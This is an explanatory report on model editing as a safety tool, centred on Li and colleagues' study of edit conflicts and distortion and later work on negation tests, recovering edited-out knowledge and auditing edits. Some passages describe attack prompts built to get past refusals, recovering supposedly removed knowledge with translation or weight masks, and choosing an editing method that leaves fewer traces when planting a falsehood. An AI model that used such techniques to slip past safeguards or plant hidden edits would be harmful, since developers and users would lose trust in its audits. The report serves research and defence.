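# What Zhoubo Li's study of editing pitfalls implies for model editing as a safety tool

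## What model editing is and why it was proposed for safety

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes a trained language model's answers on one chosen point without retraining it. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Retraining a large model to correct one answer is expensive, and further training on only the corrected example tends to damage other answers. Editing methods instead compute a small, targeted change, usually to a few of the weights.

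Safety was a motive for model editing before the work on language models began. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) argued that a single model error can have financial or even life-threatening consequences, and they looked for a way to correct one mistake without changing behaviour on other inputs. They experimented with image classification and machine translation. Most later research has edited facts, which are easy to state and check.

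Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, give the example of a model trained in 2019 that may still name Theresa May as prime minister of the United Kingdom after Boris Johnson has taken over. The outdated fact is the triple (United Kingdom, prime minister, Theresa May). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, o → o*, so that the model answers "Boris Johnson". This notation describes only the desired answer. The model doesn't store facts in a table, so each editing method is a different guess about which numbers in the model to change.

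### The four methods Li tested

Zhoubo Li, of Zhejiang University in China, is the first author of *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, an October 2023 paper on what can go wrong with such edits. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared four methods on two small models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). Both are transformers, stacks of layers that each have an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each word position separately.

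Fine-tuning is the simplest of the four methods. It computes the gradient, which shows which way to move each weight to make the new answer more likely, and adjusts the weights in small steps until the new answer is the most likely one. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one feed-forward matrix in one layer and put no limit on the size of the change.

MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, starts from the same gradient but trains small auxiliary networks on practice edits to turn it into an update that carries over to rephrased questions and leaves unrelated predictions alone. For a single training example, the gradient for a 10,000 by 10,000 weight matrix factors into two vectors of 10,000 numbers each. MEND works on these vectors because the full gradient has 100 million entries, too many for a small network to take in.

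ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) depends on a hypothesis about where a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT2-XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name, which tended to make the model lose the answer. They then restored internal states one at a time to see which of them brought back "Seattle". Apart from states just before the output, those with the largest effect were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and most of their effect came through the feed-forward parts. Meng and colleagues therefore treat one feed-forward matrix W as a key-value memory that takes in a vector representing the subject (the key) and outputs a vector carrying the subject's properties (the value).

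To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the key k* for "Space Needle" and searches for a value v* that makes the model predict "Paris". It then solves for a new matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk* = v* exactly and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to the gap between v* and the old output Wk*. The added term is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which is what "rank-one" means.

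MEMIT applies the same idea to many facts at once. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) replaced the exact constraint with a least-squares compromise between old and new associations, and spread the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more likely than the true one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% for ROME, which has to make its edits one after another. ROME and MEMIT are both locate-then-edit methods, and MEMIT is still a standard point of reference. For example, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent that family.

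Some editing methods leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC, for example, keeps edits in a separate memory and passes any question that matches one to a second model, while IKE puts the new fact into the prompt. Li and colleagues exclude all such methods, so their findings concern only edits that rewrite weights. This restriction matters because *Editing Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey by Yao, Wang and colleagues, including Li, found that methods with frozen weights generally stayed stable as edits accumulated, whereas ROME, MEMIT and MEND all deteriorated.

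### How researchers score an edit

Yao and colleagues set out the definitions that most of the field uses. Every edit has a scope, the set of inputs whose answers ought to change. Inside the scope the edited model should give the new answer, and outside it the model should behave exactly as before. Three scores follow from this:

- **Reliability** is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt itself ("Who is the prime minister of the UK?").
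- **Generalization** is the same share for rephrased or closely related prompts ("Who is the UK PM?").
- **Locality** is the share of prompts outside the scope ("What team does Messi play for?") on which the edited model still agrees with the original.

Yao and colleagues scored all four methods on GPT-J, one edit at a time. The first three columns below come from CounterFact, a set of false statements that Meng and colleagues compiled so that a method couldn't score well just because the model already found the answers likely. The last column comes from a separate set of questions whose answers follow from the edit in one step of reasoning. All figures are percentages.

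| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Implied questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.9 | 97.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| MEND | 73.8 | 74.2 | 93.8 | 11.3 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 86.6 | 93.6 | 50.9 |
| MEMIT | 99.9 | 73.1 | 97.2 | 52.7 |

Fine-tuning shows why one score is never enough. It installs the new answer almost perfectly and wrecks nearly everything around it.

Locality is the hardest of the three to measure, because someone has to choose which outside prompts to test. Meng and colleagues warned in the ROME paper that testing randomly chosen facts reveals little damage, since an edit is most likely to spill over onto neighbouring subjects. If an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball, for example, the most useful test questions are about Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson. Tests on neighbouring subjects can also understate the damage. When Yao and colleagues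 placed the edited statement before an unrelated question, locality on GPT-J was 50.4% for ROME and 60.5% for MEMIT, far below the figures in the table.

### Three safety uses and what each demands

Model editing is appealing for safety partly because of its low cost and partly because its changes are permanent. A user may be able to override an instruction that a developer puts in the prompt. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) present an editing method that reduces a model's compliance with requests to lie or to produce sexist text. They argue that changing or deleting instructions in the prompt cannot undo the edit, because it is in the weights. On two tests of instructed lying, their method raised the rate of honest answers by 6.2 and 4.6 percentage points over the best alternative, although the gain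 was statistically significant on only three of the five models.

Researchers also hoped that edits would be easier to inspect than ordinary training. Meng and colleagues closed the MEMIT paper with the prospect of "more transparent and practical ways to edit, control, and audit models", and an AI Alignment grant from Open Philanthropy supported their project. They also warned that a malicious actor could use the same tools to plant false information in a model.

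**Correcting a falsehood** seems the natural case for editing, since it fits the o → o* form exactly. The edit must also change the model's answers about facts that follow from the corrected one, or the model will contradict itself. Yao and colleagues give the example of Watts Humphrey, whose university they change from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. When asked which city Humphrey lived in as a student, the edited model should say Ann Arbor instead of Dublin. ROME and MEMIT passed about half of such tests, and MEND passed about one in nine (last column of the table).

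Model editing also has trouble with reversed facts. ROME stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so a full correction takes two edits. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) applies a stricter standard, that of a rational Bayesian agent, which revises all its connected beliefs in proportion to the evidence. An edited model's beliefs should then be logically coherent and held with appropriate confidence. The paper leaves open which language models have beliefs that can be edited.

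**Removing harmful knowledge** fits the triple less well. Yao and colleagues call the erasure of harmful and private information vital to the security of applications built on language models. But an edit of the form o → o* always writes in a new answer, and reliability measures only whether that answer now comes first, not whether the old one is still in the model. Someone who wants the old answer can also try any wording, and one success defeats the removal, so an average over paraphrases is the wrong measure for this use. *Behemoth* (2026), a study of unlearning, mentions earlier work that recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge by translating the prompts into another language. Researchers still pursue the idea, and a paper Zexi Li announced in May 2025 found that editing methods are strong baselines for unlearning "to some extent".

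**Detoxification** means getting a model to decline harmful requests instead of answering them. According to *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), some early approaches steered the output during generation without changing the weights. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues proposed editing the weights and introduced a benchmark, SafeEdit, to test the idea. Their edit starts from a single example, which consists of a harmful question inside an attack prompt (text designed to get past a model's refusals), one unsafe response and one safe response.

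An edit that makes a model refuse only the request it was edited on is not useful for safety. The model has to refuse other harmful questions and attack prompts with quite different wording, while still answering ordinary requests normally. This scope is much wider than that of a factual edit and harder to define. Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME also use the subject of a sentence to find where in the weights to edit, and an attack prompt that runs over several sentences often has no clear subject.

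### What Li's paper covers

The experiments in the pitfalls paper test edits to facts and don't measure whether a model refuses a harmful request or whether dangerous knowledge survives an edit. Safety comes up only in the introduction, which lists harmful or offensive output and outdated knowledge as reasons for editing, and in the conclusion, which describes editing as a way to help "update, sanitize, or personalize" models. In their slides for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add bias and misinformation to these reasons and acknowledge that "we do NOT fully understand knowledge structure in LLMs".

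Li's other publications add little on safety. In August 2024, the dblp bibliography listed two editing papers under Li's name, the pitfalls paper and the survey. Most of the rest deal with knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as triples. In the survey, Li and seven co-authors briefly say that editing could help suppress harmful language and bring models closer to users' values, and warn that malicious edits could make a model produce harmful text.

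The SafeEdit paper, which proposed detoxifying models by editing them, appeared in March 2024. Li did not co-write it, but it came from the same group as Li's study of editing pitfalls, and the two papers share four authors: Ningyu Zhang, Yunzhi Yao, Mengru Wang and Huajun Chen.

Li's paper contributes to the safety question by testing edits that bear on one another, which earlier work had left out. Researchers usually make one edit, score it and undo it before making the next. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to apply thousands of edits at once, but they first removed any that gave the same subject and relation two different objects. A deployed model would have no such protection, because its developers would correct it repeatedly and some corrections would bear on earlier ones.

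## Li's evidence that edits conflict and distort other answers

Li and colleagues built two datasets to test how edits interact. CONFLICTEDIT contains pairs of edits in which the second should overrule the first. It tests for knowledge conflict, the inconsistency that remains when an earlier answer survives a later edit. ROUNDEDIT contains edits that change an answer and then change it back. It tests for knowledge distortion, a shift in the model's probabilities for other true answers.

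### When a later edit should overrule an earlier one

In a reverse edit, the two edits describe the same fact in opposite directions. Suppose a developer changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and later changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The edits have different subjects and relations but concern the same marriage, so after the second edit the model should no longer answer that Marie's husband is Jacques.

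A composite edit connects two facts through a third, the "tied fact", which should not change. Here the tied fact is that *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare. The first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the second changes Shakespeare's language from French to German. Li and colleagues then expect the model to answer that *Hamlet* is in German. This is disputable because an author can write in two languages. Another of their rules, that a mother's husband is the father of her child, also has exceptions, so reverse edits are the cleaner test.

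Li and colleagues took the rules and facts from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples, and sampled the replacement objects. They made 2,500 pairs of each type, except for composite edits on GPT2-XL, where they made 2,000 because that model got fewer of the tied facts right. Each score is an average over the edited prompt and a set of rephrasings.

To define the three measures, let k_o be the old fact that the second edit should remove (Marie's husband is Jacques) and k_n the new fact that should replace it.

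- **Conflict Score** is the share of pairs for which the edited model finds k_n more probable than k_o. In explicit mode, k_n is the second edit as the developer made it ("Jacques's wife is Maurice"). In implicit mode, k_n is something that follows from it ("Maurice's husband is Jacques", or "*Hamlet* is in German").
- **Conflict Magnitude** is the proportion by which the second edit lowers the probability of the old fact: (p₁(k_o) − p₂(k_o)) / p₁(k_o), where p₁ is the probability after the first edit and p₂ the probability after both.
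- **Tied Fact Damage** applies the same formula to the tied fact, so a lower figure is better.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after the first edit the model gives "Jacques" a probability of 0.80 as Marie's husband. After the second edit, this falls only to 0.78, and "Jacques" has a probability of 0.05 as Maurice's husband. The Conflict Magnitude is the drop of 0.02 divided by 0.80, or 2.5%. The pair fails the implicit test because 0.05 is less than 0.78. If a composite edit lowered the probability of the tied fact from 0.40 to 0.08, the Tied Fact Damage would be 80%.

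These are the actual results for GPT-J, in per cent:

| Method | Single edit, success | Reverse, explicit score | Reverse, implicit score | Reverse, magnitude | Composite, implicit score | Composite, magnitude | Tied Fact Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.60 | 4.16 | 97.20 | 88.92 | 88.98 | 89.97 |
| MEND | 100.0 | 88.92 | 6.40 | 60.72 | 73.52 | 63.99 | 42.95 |
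| ROME | 100.0 | 56.84 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 29.24 | 39.27 | 81.02 |
| MEMIT | 100.0 | 55.16 | 0.00 | −1.18 | 49.28 | 28.78 | 64.51 |

ROME succeeds on all single edits but fails every implicit reverse test. Its Conflict Magnitude of 0.06% means that the second edit leaves the old fact almost as probable as before. This happens because ROME attaches the first edit to "Marie" and the second to "Jacques", so the second edit doesn't change what the model predicts after Marie's name. The explicit score of 57% fits this explanation, because both edits are in the model at once and which one is more probable is close to chance.

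The problem is specific to logically related facts. When Li and colleagues edited the same fact twice in the same form, ROME's second edit lowered the first answer's probability by 94% on GPT-J, and the newer answer was more probable than the first in 99.8% of cases. A developer can therefore update a fact repeatedly as long as each edit has the same subject and relation.

The paper's text and table differ on which methods keep the old fact on reverse edits. The text lists MEND and MEMIT, but in the table only ROME and MEMIT have a Conflict Magnitude near zero on both models, while MEND lowers the old fact's probability by about 60%. The table is more reliable here, because the same paragraph of the text also reports a high Conflict Magnitude for MEND.

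Fine-tuning looks much better on reverse edits, with a Conflict Magnitude of 97.20%. But this measure rises with any fall in the old fact's probability, including one caused by general damage. On composite edits, fine-tuning lowers the probability of the outdated fact by 88.98% and that of the tied fact, which is still true and should have been spared, by 89.97%. It also scores only 4% on the implicit reverse test, so it doesn't carry the edit through to its consequences either.

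### When an answer is changed and then changed back

Many questions have more than one true answer. In one ROUNDEDIT example, the question is which awards Uri Avnery received, and the five listed answers are the Sokolov Award, the Right Livelihood Award, the Blue Planet Award, the Carl von Ossietzky Prize and the Bruno Kreisky Award. The first edit replaces the Sokolov Award with a false answer, "Hero of the Mongolian People's Republic". The second edit restores the Sokolov Award. Ideally, the model would then treat all five answers as it did before the edits.

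Li and colleagues compare the model before the first edit with the model after the second, using three measures. **Distortion** is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities for the five answers, after each set is rescaled to sum to one. This divergence measures how far the two sets are from their average, and is zero if they are identical. **Ignore Rate** is the share of the other true answers, here four, that became less probable. **Failure Rate** is the share of cases with an Ignore Rate above 50%. For example, if three of the four other awards became less probable, the Ignore Rate would be 75% and the case would count as a failure.

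The dataset has an easy split, in which the edited answer is close in meaning to the other true answers, and a hard split, in which it is not. The results for GPT-J on the hard split are:

| Method | Success | Distortion | Ignore Rate | Failure Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 16.12 | 97.48 | 97.32 |
| MEND | 99.12 | 14.35 | 87.64 | 86.56 |
| ROME | 99.80 | 13.95 | 78.98 | 77.60 |
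| MEMIT | 99.72 | 13.50 | 72.03 | 70.44 |
| MEMIT with Multi-Label Edit | 80.34 | 2.72 | 3.84 | 1.12 |

MEMIT's edits succeed 99.72% of the time, but they also lower the probability of 72.03% of the other true answers. On the easy split they lower 56.91%, perhaps because an edit that raises the probability of one military college also raises that of similar ones.

The Ignore Rate needs careful interpretation because it counts any fall in probability, however small, and some falls are unavoidable. If an edit gives one award a probability of 0.95, the other four can share at most 0.05. In *Editing the Mind of Giants*, an early survey of editing's side effects, Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the same test on IKE and SERAC, two methods that leave the weights unchanged. IKE had an Ignore Rate of 73.53%, about the same as MEMIT's. SERAC had the lowest Distortion of the methods in their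 table (3.78) and the highest Ignore Rate (99.62%), so nearly all the other answers became less probable but their relative probabilities changed little. Its edits also succeeded only half the time. Part of what Li and colleagues call distortion therefore comes from favouring one true answer over the rest, not from rewriting weights.

### What Multi-Label Edit protects

Li and colleagues propose a remedy, Multi-Label Edit, which uses MEMIT's ability to make several edits at once to write in three true answers together instead of one. On GPT-J's hard split, it cuts the Ignore Rate from 72.03% to 3.84%, but success also falls from 99.72% to 80.34%. On GPT2-XL's hard split, success falls by only 1.5 percentage points.

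The three answers come from the dataset. In the data that Li and colleagues released with their code, every ROUNDEDIT record lists the true answers for its question, and the Ignore Rate is calculated from those same answers. An edit that writes in an answer normally raises its probability, so a low Ignore Rate for the listed answers is nearly guaranteed. Li and colleagues give no separate score for true answers that the edit did not include. Their result shows that a developer can protect true answers by listing them, but not that the method protects unlisted ones, which is what a developer correcting a deployed model would need.

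### What the usual locality test misses

Li and colleagues point out that the standard locality test, which goes back to the ROME paper, uses questions about the same relation for other subjects. After an edit to Avnery's awards, the test would cover other people's awards, but not Avnery's remaining four or facts that a logical rule connects to the edit. An edit can therefore pass the test and still do the damage shown in both tables above.

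Yao and colleagues had already closed part of this gap by testing other facts about the edited subject. In the figures that Hsueh and colleagues collected, ROME preserved 78.94% of these facts on GPT-J. The same method and model had a Tied Fact Damage of 81.02%, even though the tied fact usually shares its subject with the second edit. Both results are possible because this kind of locality score measures how often the model still gives the right answer, while Tied Fact Damage measures how much probability that answer loses. An answer can lose four fifths of its probability and still rank first. The loss matters later, when a rephrased question or a further edit pushes the weakened answer into second place.

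A developer who corrects a falsehood about a drug, for example, would therefore need to check the model's answers about the drug's other properties, whatever follows from them, and the same property of other drugs.

### Whether the damage is irreversible

In their abstract, Li and colleagues write that editing can "irrevocably warp" a model's knowledge. Their evidence is the round edit, which changes an answer and then changes it back. It supports the narrower claim that a model can return to its original answer without returning to its original weights. The first edit adds Δ₁ to the weights W, and the second adds Δ₂. The editing method computes Δ₂ to make the original answer probable again, but nothing requires Δ₂ to equal −Δ₁, so the final weights W + Δ₁ + Δ₂ generally differ from W.

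More recent work supports the claim in this form. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 facts into Llama-3-8B, a newer model, then overwrote them with false answers, and then repeated the original edits. After each round, they asked the model to choose between competing answers. With AlphaEdit, a recent locate-then-edit method, the model chose the intended answer 79.4% of the time after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third, so repeating the original edits did not restore the original result. The model had been through 3,000 edits by then, and general damage from so many edits may account for some of the loss.

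A developer who kept the original weights can undo the damage much more simply by loading them again. Subtracting a stored Δ₁ has the same effect if no other edit has followed.

Someone who has only the edited model can often recover the old answer. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces and sorted them by size. A ROME edit makes its new answer so prominent that it shows up mainly in the largest pieces, and deleting up to 15 of these often undoes the edit. At the best setting for each model, this restored the original output for 94% of edits on GPT2-XL, 80% on GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and 63% on Qwen2.5-7B. The tests covered only single edits, and the score is based only on the next token the model predicts, so it doesn't measure whether the probabilities of other true answers also recovered.

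Deleting the largest pieces removes good edits along with bad ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) shrink only the entries within those pieces that matter most for the facts they want to reverse. They report that this method can separate edits when there is a moderate number of them. It is still safer for a developer to keep the original weights and a record of every change.

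### Checking for conflicts before editing

Li and colleagues suggest using logical rules to detect conflicts. Several of them helped build a prototype that does this, which Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024) describe in *OneEdit*. It pairs the language model with a knowledge graph that records the facts that the model's answers should currently reflect. A small language model turns a request such as "Change the President of the USA to Biden" into a triple, which the system then looks up in the graph.

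If the graph holds a different object for the same subject and relation, OneEdit retrieves the earlier edit's stored weight change and subtracts it from the model before making the new edit. If the relation is reversible, as "husband" is, OneEdit also constructs the reversed triple, checks both triples against the graph and edits both into the model. It would therefore detect the conflict in the Marie and Jacques case before the second edit changed the weights.

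On questions about American politicians, adding OneEdit to MEMIT raised GPT-J's accuracy on reversed questions from 58.1% to 95.7% and hardly changed reliability. When three users in turn edited the same fact to different answers, adding OneEdit raised locality from 32.8% to 98.3% and accuracy on reversed questions from 54.4% to 85.6%, but reliability fell from 98.7% to 83.2%. Zhang and colleagues did not report Conflict Magnitude, so it is unclear how much of each old answer remained.

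The system can detect only conflicts that its graph covers, and the experiments started from about 500 entities in two subject areas. Zhang and colleagues also say that the system's performance drops when the small model extracts the wrong triple. Subtracting an old edit removes its direct contribution, but any later edits were computed while that contribution was in place. Harmful behaviour also can rarely be expressed as a triple that a database could look up.

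### Newer models and newer measures

GPT2-XL and GPT-J date from 2019 and 2021 and are tiny by current standards. The edits are also artificial. For example, one pair makes Mary Campbell of Mamore the spouse of Mary Leakey, and then makes Andres Ehin the father of Leakey's son. Real corrections might cause less conflict because they usually replace a false answer with a true one that fits the model's other knowledge. The exact percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to current models. The failure on reverse edits is more likely to carry over for methods that attach each edit to its subject, because it follows from that design. ROME scored 0.00 on the implicit test with both models.

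Researchers have since measured related problems in other ways. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) introduces a "conflict rate", the share of questions on which a model supports two incompatible statements in different contexts, and reports that editing often raises this rate for related facts. The "Conflict Index" in *MuEdit* (2026) measures how much different editing tasks interfere with one another, not logical contradiction.

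The closest successor to Li's work on distortion is KLOD, a fine-tuning method by Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the new answer's probability towards 1 and doesn't control how the probabilities of the alternatives change. KLOD stops raising it at a set threshold, 0.85 in the main experiments, and penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of all the other possible next tokens. Unlike Multi-Label Edit, it needs no list of true answers. It preserves the proportions among the alternatives but lets their total probability shrink, so it might still do badly on Li's Ignore Rate, which counts every fall in an alternative's probability.

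After 3,000 edits from CounterFact to Llama-3-8B, KLOD had a locality of 44.75%, compared with 1.87% for the closest fine-tuning method, and both had a reliability above 99%. When Jeong and colleagues removed the penalty on the alternatives, locality fell to 9.15%, which suggests that shifts among the other answers were a large part of the problem. The improvement in locality came with lower generalization, 47.37% compared with 55.83%. Jeong and colleagues say that KLOD reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it, and more than half of the answers in the locality test still changed. They also trained on all 3,000 edits together, so the experiment doesn't test whether a later correction overrides an earlier one.

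## Whether an edit replaces a fact or hides it, and whether it can be audited

Li and colleagues measured how an edit affects related facts. Later studies examine whether the model has learned the edited fact itself, or whether the edit has only linked a name to a new word and left the old answer in the model.

### The negation and true-or-false tests

If a developer edits a model so that it completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French", the usual reliability score counts the edit as a success. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) added "not" to the prompt. A model that had learned the new fact should not complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

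They tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of four datasets they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They also ran the test in reverse, editing the model with "is not English" and then prompting it with "is". In the true-or-false test, they gave the model the complete new statement and told it to answer only "True" or "False". These are the results for MEMIT, in per cent (MCF is a version of CounterFact):

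| Model and dataset | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | Edited with "is not", new answer after "is" | Answers "True" to the new statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MCF | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| Llama, ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| Llama, WCF | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 | 60.9 |
| Llama, MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen, MCF | 93.4 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen, ZsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 48.8 |
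| Qwen, WCF | 58.0 | 14.8 | 39.4 | 13.6 |
| Qwen, MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 14.9 |

The design of these methods suggests why "not" makes so little difference. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the name "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". MEMIT and similar methods insert the new answer at the name, before the model processes the word that should determine whether that answer applies. Liu and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. They conclude that edits probably exploit shortcuts in the network and don't change the knowledge stored in it.

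That conclusion needs a control, but Liu and colleagues do not report how unedited models complete the same negated sentences. If an unedited model often completes "is not" with "French", then edited facts behave like ordinary ones, and the weakness lies in how models handle negation. An unedited model might even correctly complete "is not" with "English", since Darrieux's mother tongue is not English.

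The reversed test is harder to explain away. An unedited model would normally answer the plain prompt with "French". After an edit with a sentence that says the answer is not English, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to the plain prompt in 81.5% of MCF cases.

The results on WCF are more mixed than Liu and colleagues suggest when they write that all nine methods "collapse" under negation. Llama-3-8B, edited with each of the nine methods, gave exactly the new answer after "is not" in only 4% to 8% of cases, so an edited model can respond to the word "not". But it still gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 76% to 81% of cases, which is the looser measure that most editing papers use.

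For the true-or-false test, Liu and colleagues used the unedited model only to select cases. They dropped statements that it did not clearly label true or false, and statements that the model labeled true both before and after the edit. The accuracy therefore mainly reflects how often an edit turned a "False" into a "True". On MCF, Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but labeled the matching statement true only 37.3% of the time. Llama-3-8B did better, reaching 76.5% with AlphaEdit.

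Part of this gap may arise because the model has to follow a chat-style instruction instead of finishing a sentence. Liu and colleagues also don't report how often an unedited model rejects statements that it would complete correctly. Even so, a user who asks a medical chatbot "Is this dose safe?" is asking a true-or-false question, so a developer who corrects a wrong dose should test negated and yes-or-no versions of the question before and after the edit.

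### Correcting answers that a model really gets wrong

Many test edits replace a true answer with a false one instead of correcting an error. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, HalluEditBench, from questions that each model had answered wrongly. Earlier researchers had not checked whether models answered the test questions wrongly before editing. On three widely used test sets, an unedited Llama-2-7B already got between 37% and 61% of the answers right.

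The check changed the results for FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, which scored close to 100% on the older sets but only about 60% on the verified errors of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues also scored the unedited models on the follow-up questions, which gives a baseline that the negation test lacks. Most methods made the model worse at questions that take two to six steps of reasoning from the corrected fact.

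Side effects were also large. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, five of the seven methods changed more than 60% of the model's answers to other questions about the same subject. One clear strength of ROME and MEMIT on these two models was that the corrected answers mostly held when the user objected to them for up to ten turns. In-context editing and GRACE, which leave the original weights unchanged, corrected more errors at first, but their corrections were less likely to hold when the user objected.

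### Whether removed knowledge is still in the model

An edit meant to remove harmful knowledge must also make the old answer hard to recover. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether ROME and MEMIT do this. They looked for a mask, a single set of positions in the edited weights that would cancel edits to many unrelated facts when switched off. They learned the mask from one group of edits and applied it unchanged to edits they had held back.

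The mask switched off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer. On held-back edits to GPT2-XL, a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion weights, and Qwen2.5-7B, it made the original answer more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases, compared with at most 7% without the mask. Holmov and colleagues also applied a stricter test, and found that the model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of cases. For ROME edits to kinds of facts that the mask had never covered, the original answer was more probable than the new one in 77% of cases on GPT2-XL and 59% on Llama-3.2.

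Holmov and colleagues explain this suppression through attention. An edit writes an unusually strong signal into the edited layer, and attention in later layers draws on it so heavily that the old answer doesn't surface. The feed-forward parts of those layers behave much as they did before the edit. Switching off the masked weights removes the excess attention, and the old answer returns. On this account, an edit suppresses a fact without erasing it. Holmov and colleagues suggest this is also why edits fail to carry over to related facts, as in Li's reverse test.

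Holmov and colleagues tested whether edits depend on these weights by keeping the mask in place while ROME made new edits. ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They call the mechanism necessary, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without it. The study covers only ROME and MEMIT on models of up to 7 billion weights, and its attention analysis covers only the two smaller models.

The old answer's survival is not very surprising, because ROME changes only one matrix and leaves intact whatever the other layers contribute to that answer. The mask also provides evidence that someone can often recover the answer without having the original weights or knowing which fact the developer edited.

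This is a serious failure for a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing its weights. The edited model may pass every test of its answers and still contain what the developer meant to delete. A fair comparison of editing with machine unlearning would therefore have to include attempts to recover that knowledge. The edits in this study also involved simple facts, such as a person's native language. Hazardous knowledge often consists of many connected facts and procedures, which would be harder to remove one triple at a time.

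### What an audit can establish

An auditor might want to know which weights changed, which behaviours changed, or whether someone can undo the change.

Anyone who has both versions of the model can find exactly which weights changed, and by how much, by subtracting one version from the other. This also works after ordinary fine-tuning, but a ROME edit should alter only one matrix, so a reviewer can also confirm that the rest of the model is untouched.

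**Which behaviours changed** is much harder to determine, and Li's results concern this question. An exact record of the weight change does not show which answers it affects. Someone has to choose what to ask the model, and Li and colleagues found damage in areas that the standard questions did not cover.

A developer who saved the original weights can undo an edit by loading them. Someone who has downloaded only the edited model has to try to reverse the edit from that model, and several studies have tested how well this works.

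### Finding edits without the original model

In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state and next-word probabilities to tell edited facts from unedited ones. This can work because ROME and MEMIT tend to make a model give the new answer an unusually high probability. For example, Holmov and colleagues found that GPT2-XL gave new answers an average probability of 0.87 after editing with ROME, whereas the unedited model had given the original answers only 0.045.

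The classifier needed only 126 training examples. Its F1 score combines the share of flagged facts that had been edited with the share of edited facts that it flagged. The score was 74% to 98% for ROME and MEMIT on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For MEND and a similar method, MALMEN, it was 54% to 81%. A classifier trained on an edited base model also worked on instruction-tuned versions of that model, so an auditor could train one on practice edits.

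With this method, an auditor has to know which editing technique to look for and can only check facts they think to ask about, so an edit to an obscure fact could easily escape notice. A positive result also doesn't show whether the edit planted a falsehood or made a legitimate correction.

In later work on tracing edits, Youssef and colleagues removed the need for a list of suspect facts. They trained one layer of a model on 600 example edits so that the model would output the answer an edit had inserted, using only the edited weights. For ROME and a close variant, this method recovered the inserted answer in 89% to more than 99% of cases across four models. For MEMIT, accuracy was 91% on Qwen2.5-7B and 66% on Mistral-7B.

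This gives an auditor only part of the edited fact. They might learn that someone wrote in "Paris", but would still need to find out which fact about Paris the edit added. A separate classifier that picked the edited relation from 30 possibilities was right 65% of the time on GPT2-XL but only 27% on Llama-3-8B.

Tracing accuracy was below 3% on AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to minimize interference with the knowledge it is meant to preserve, and Youssef and colleagues think this makes the new answer less prominent in the weights. An edit that interferes less with other knowledge can therefore be harder to audit, and someone planting a falsehood can choose the method that leaves the fewest traces.

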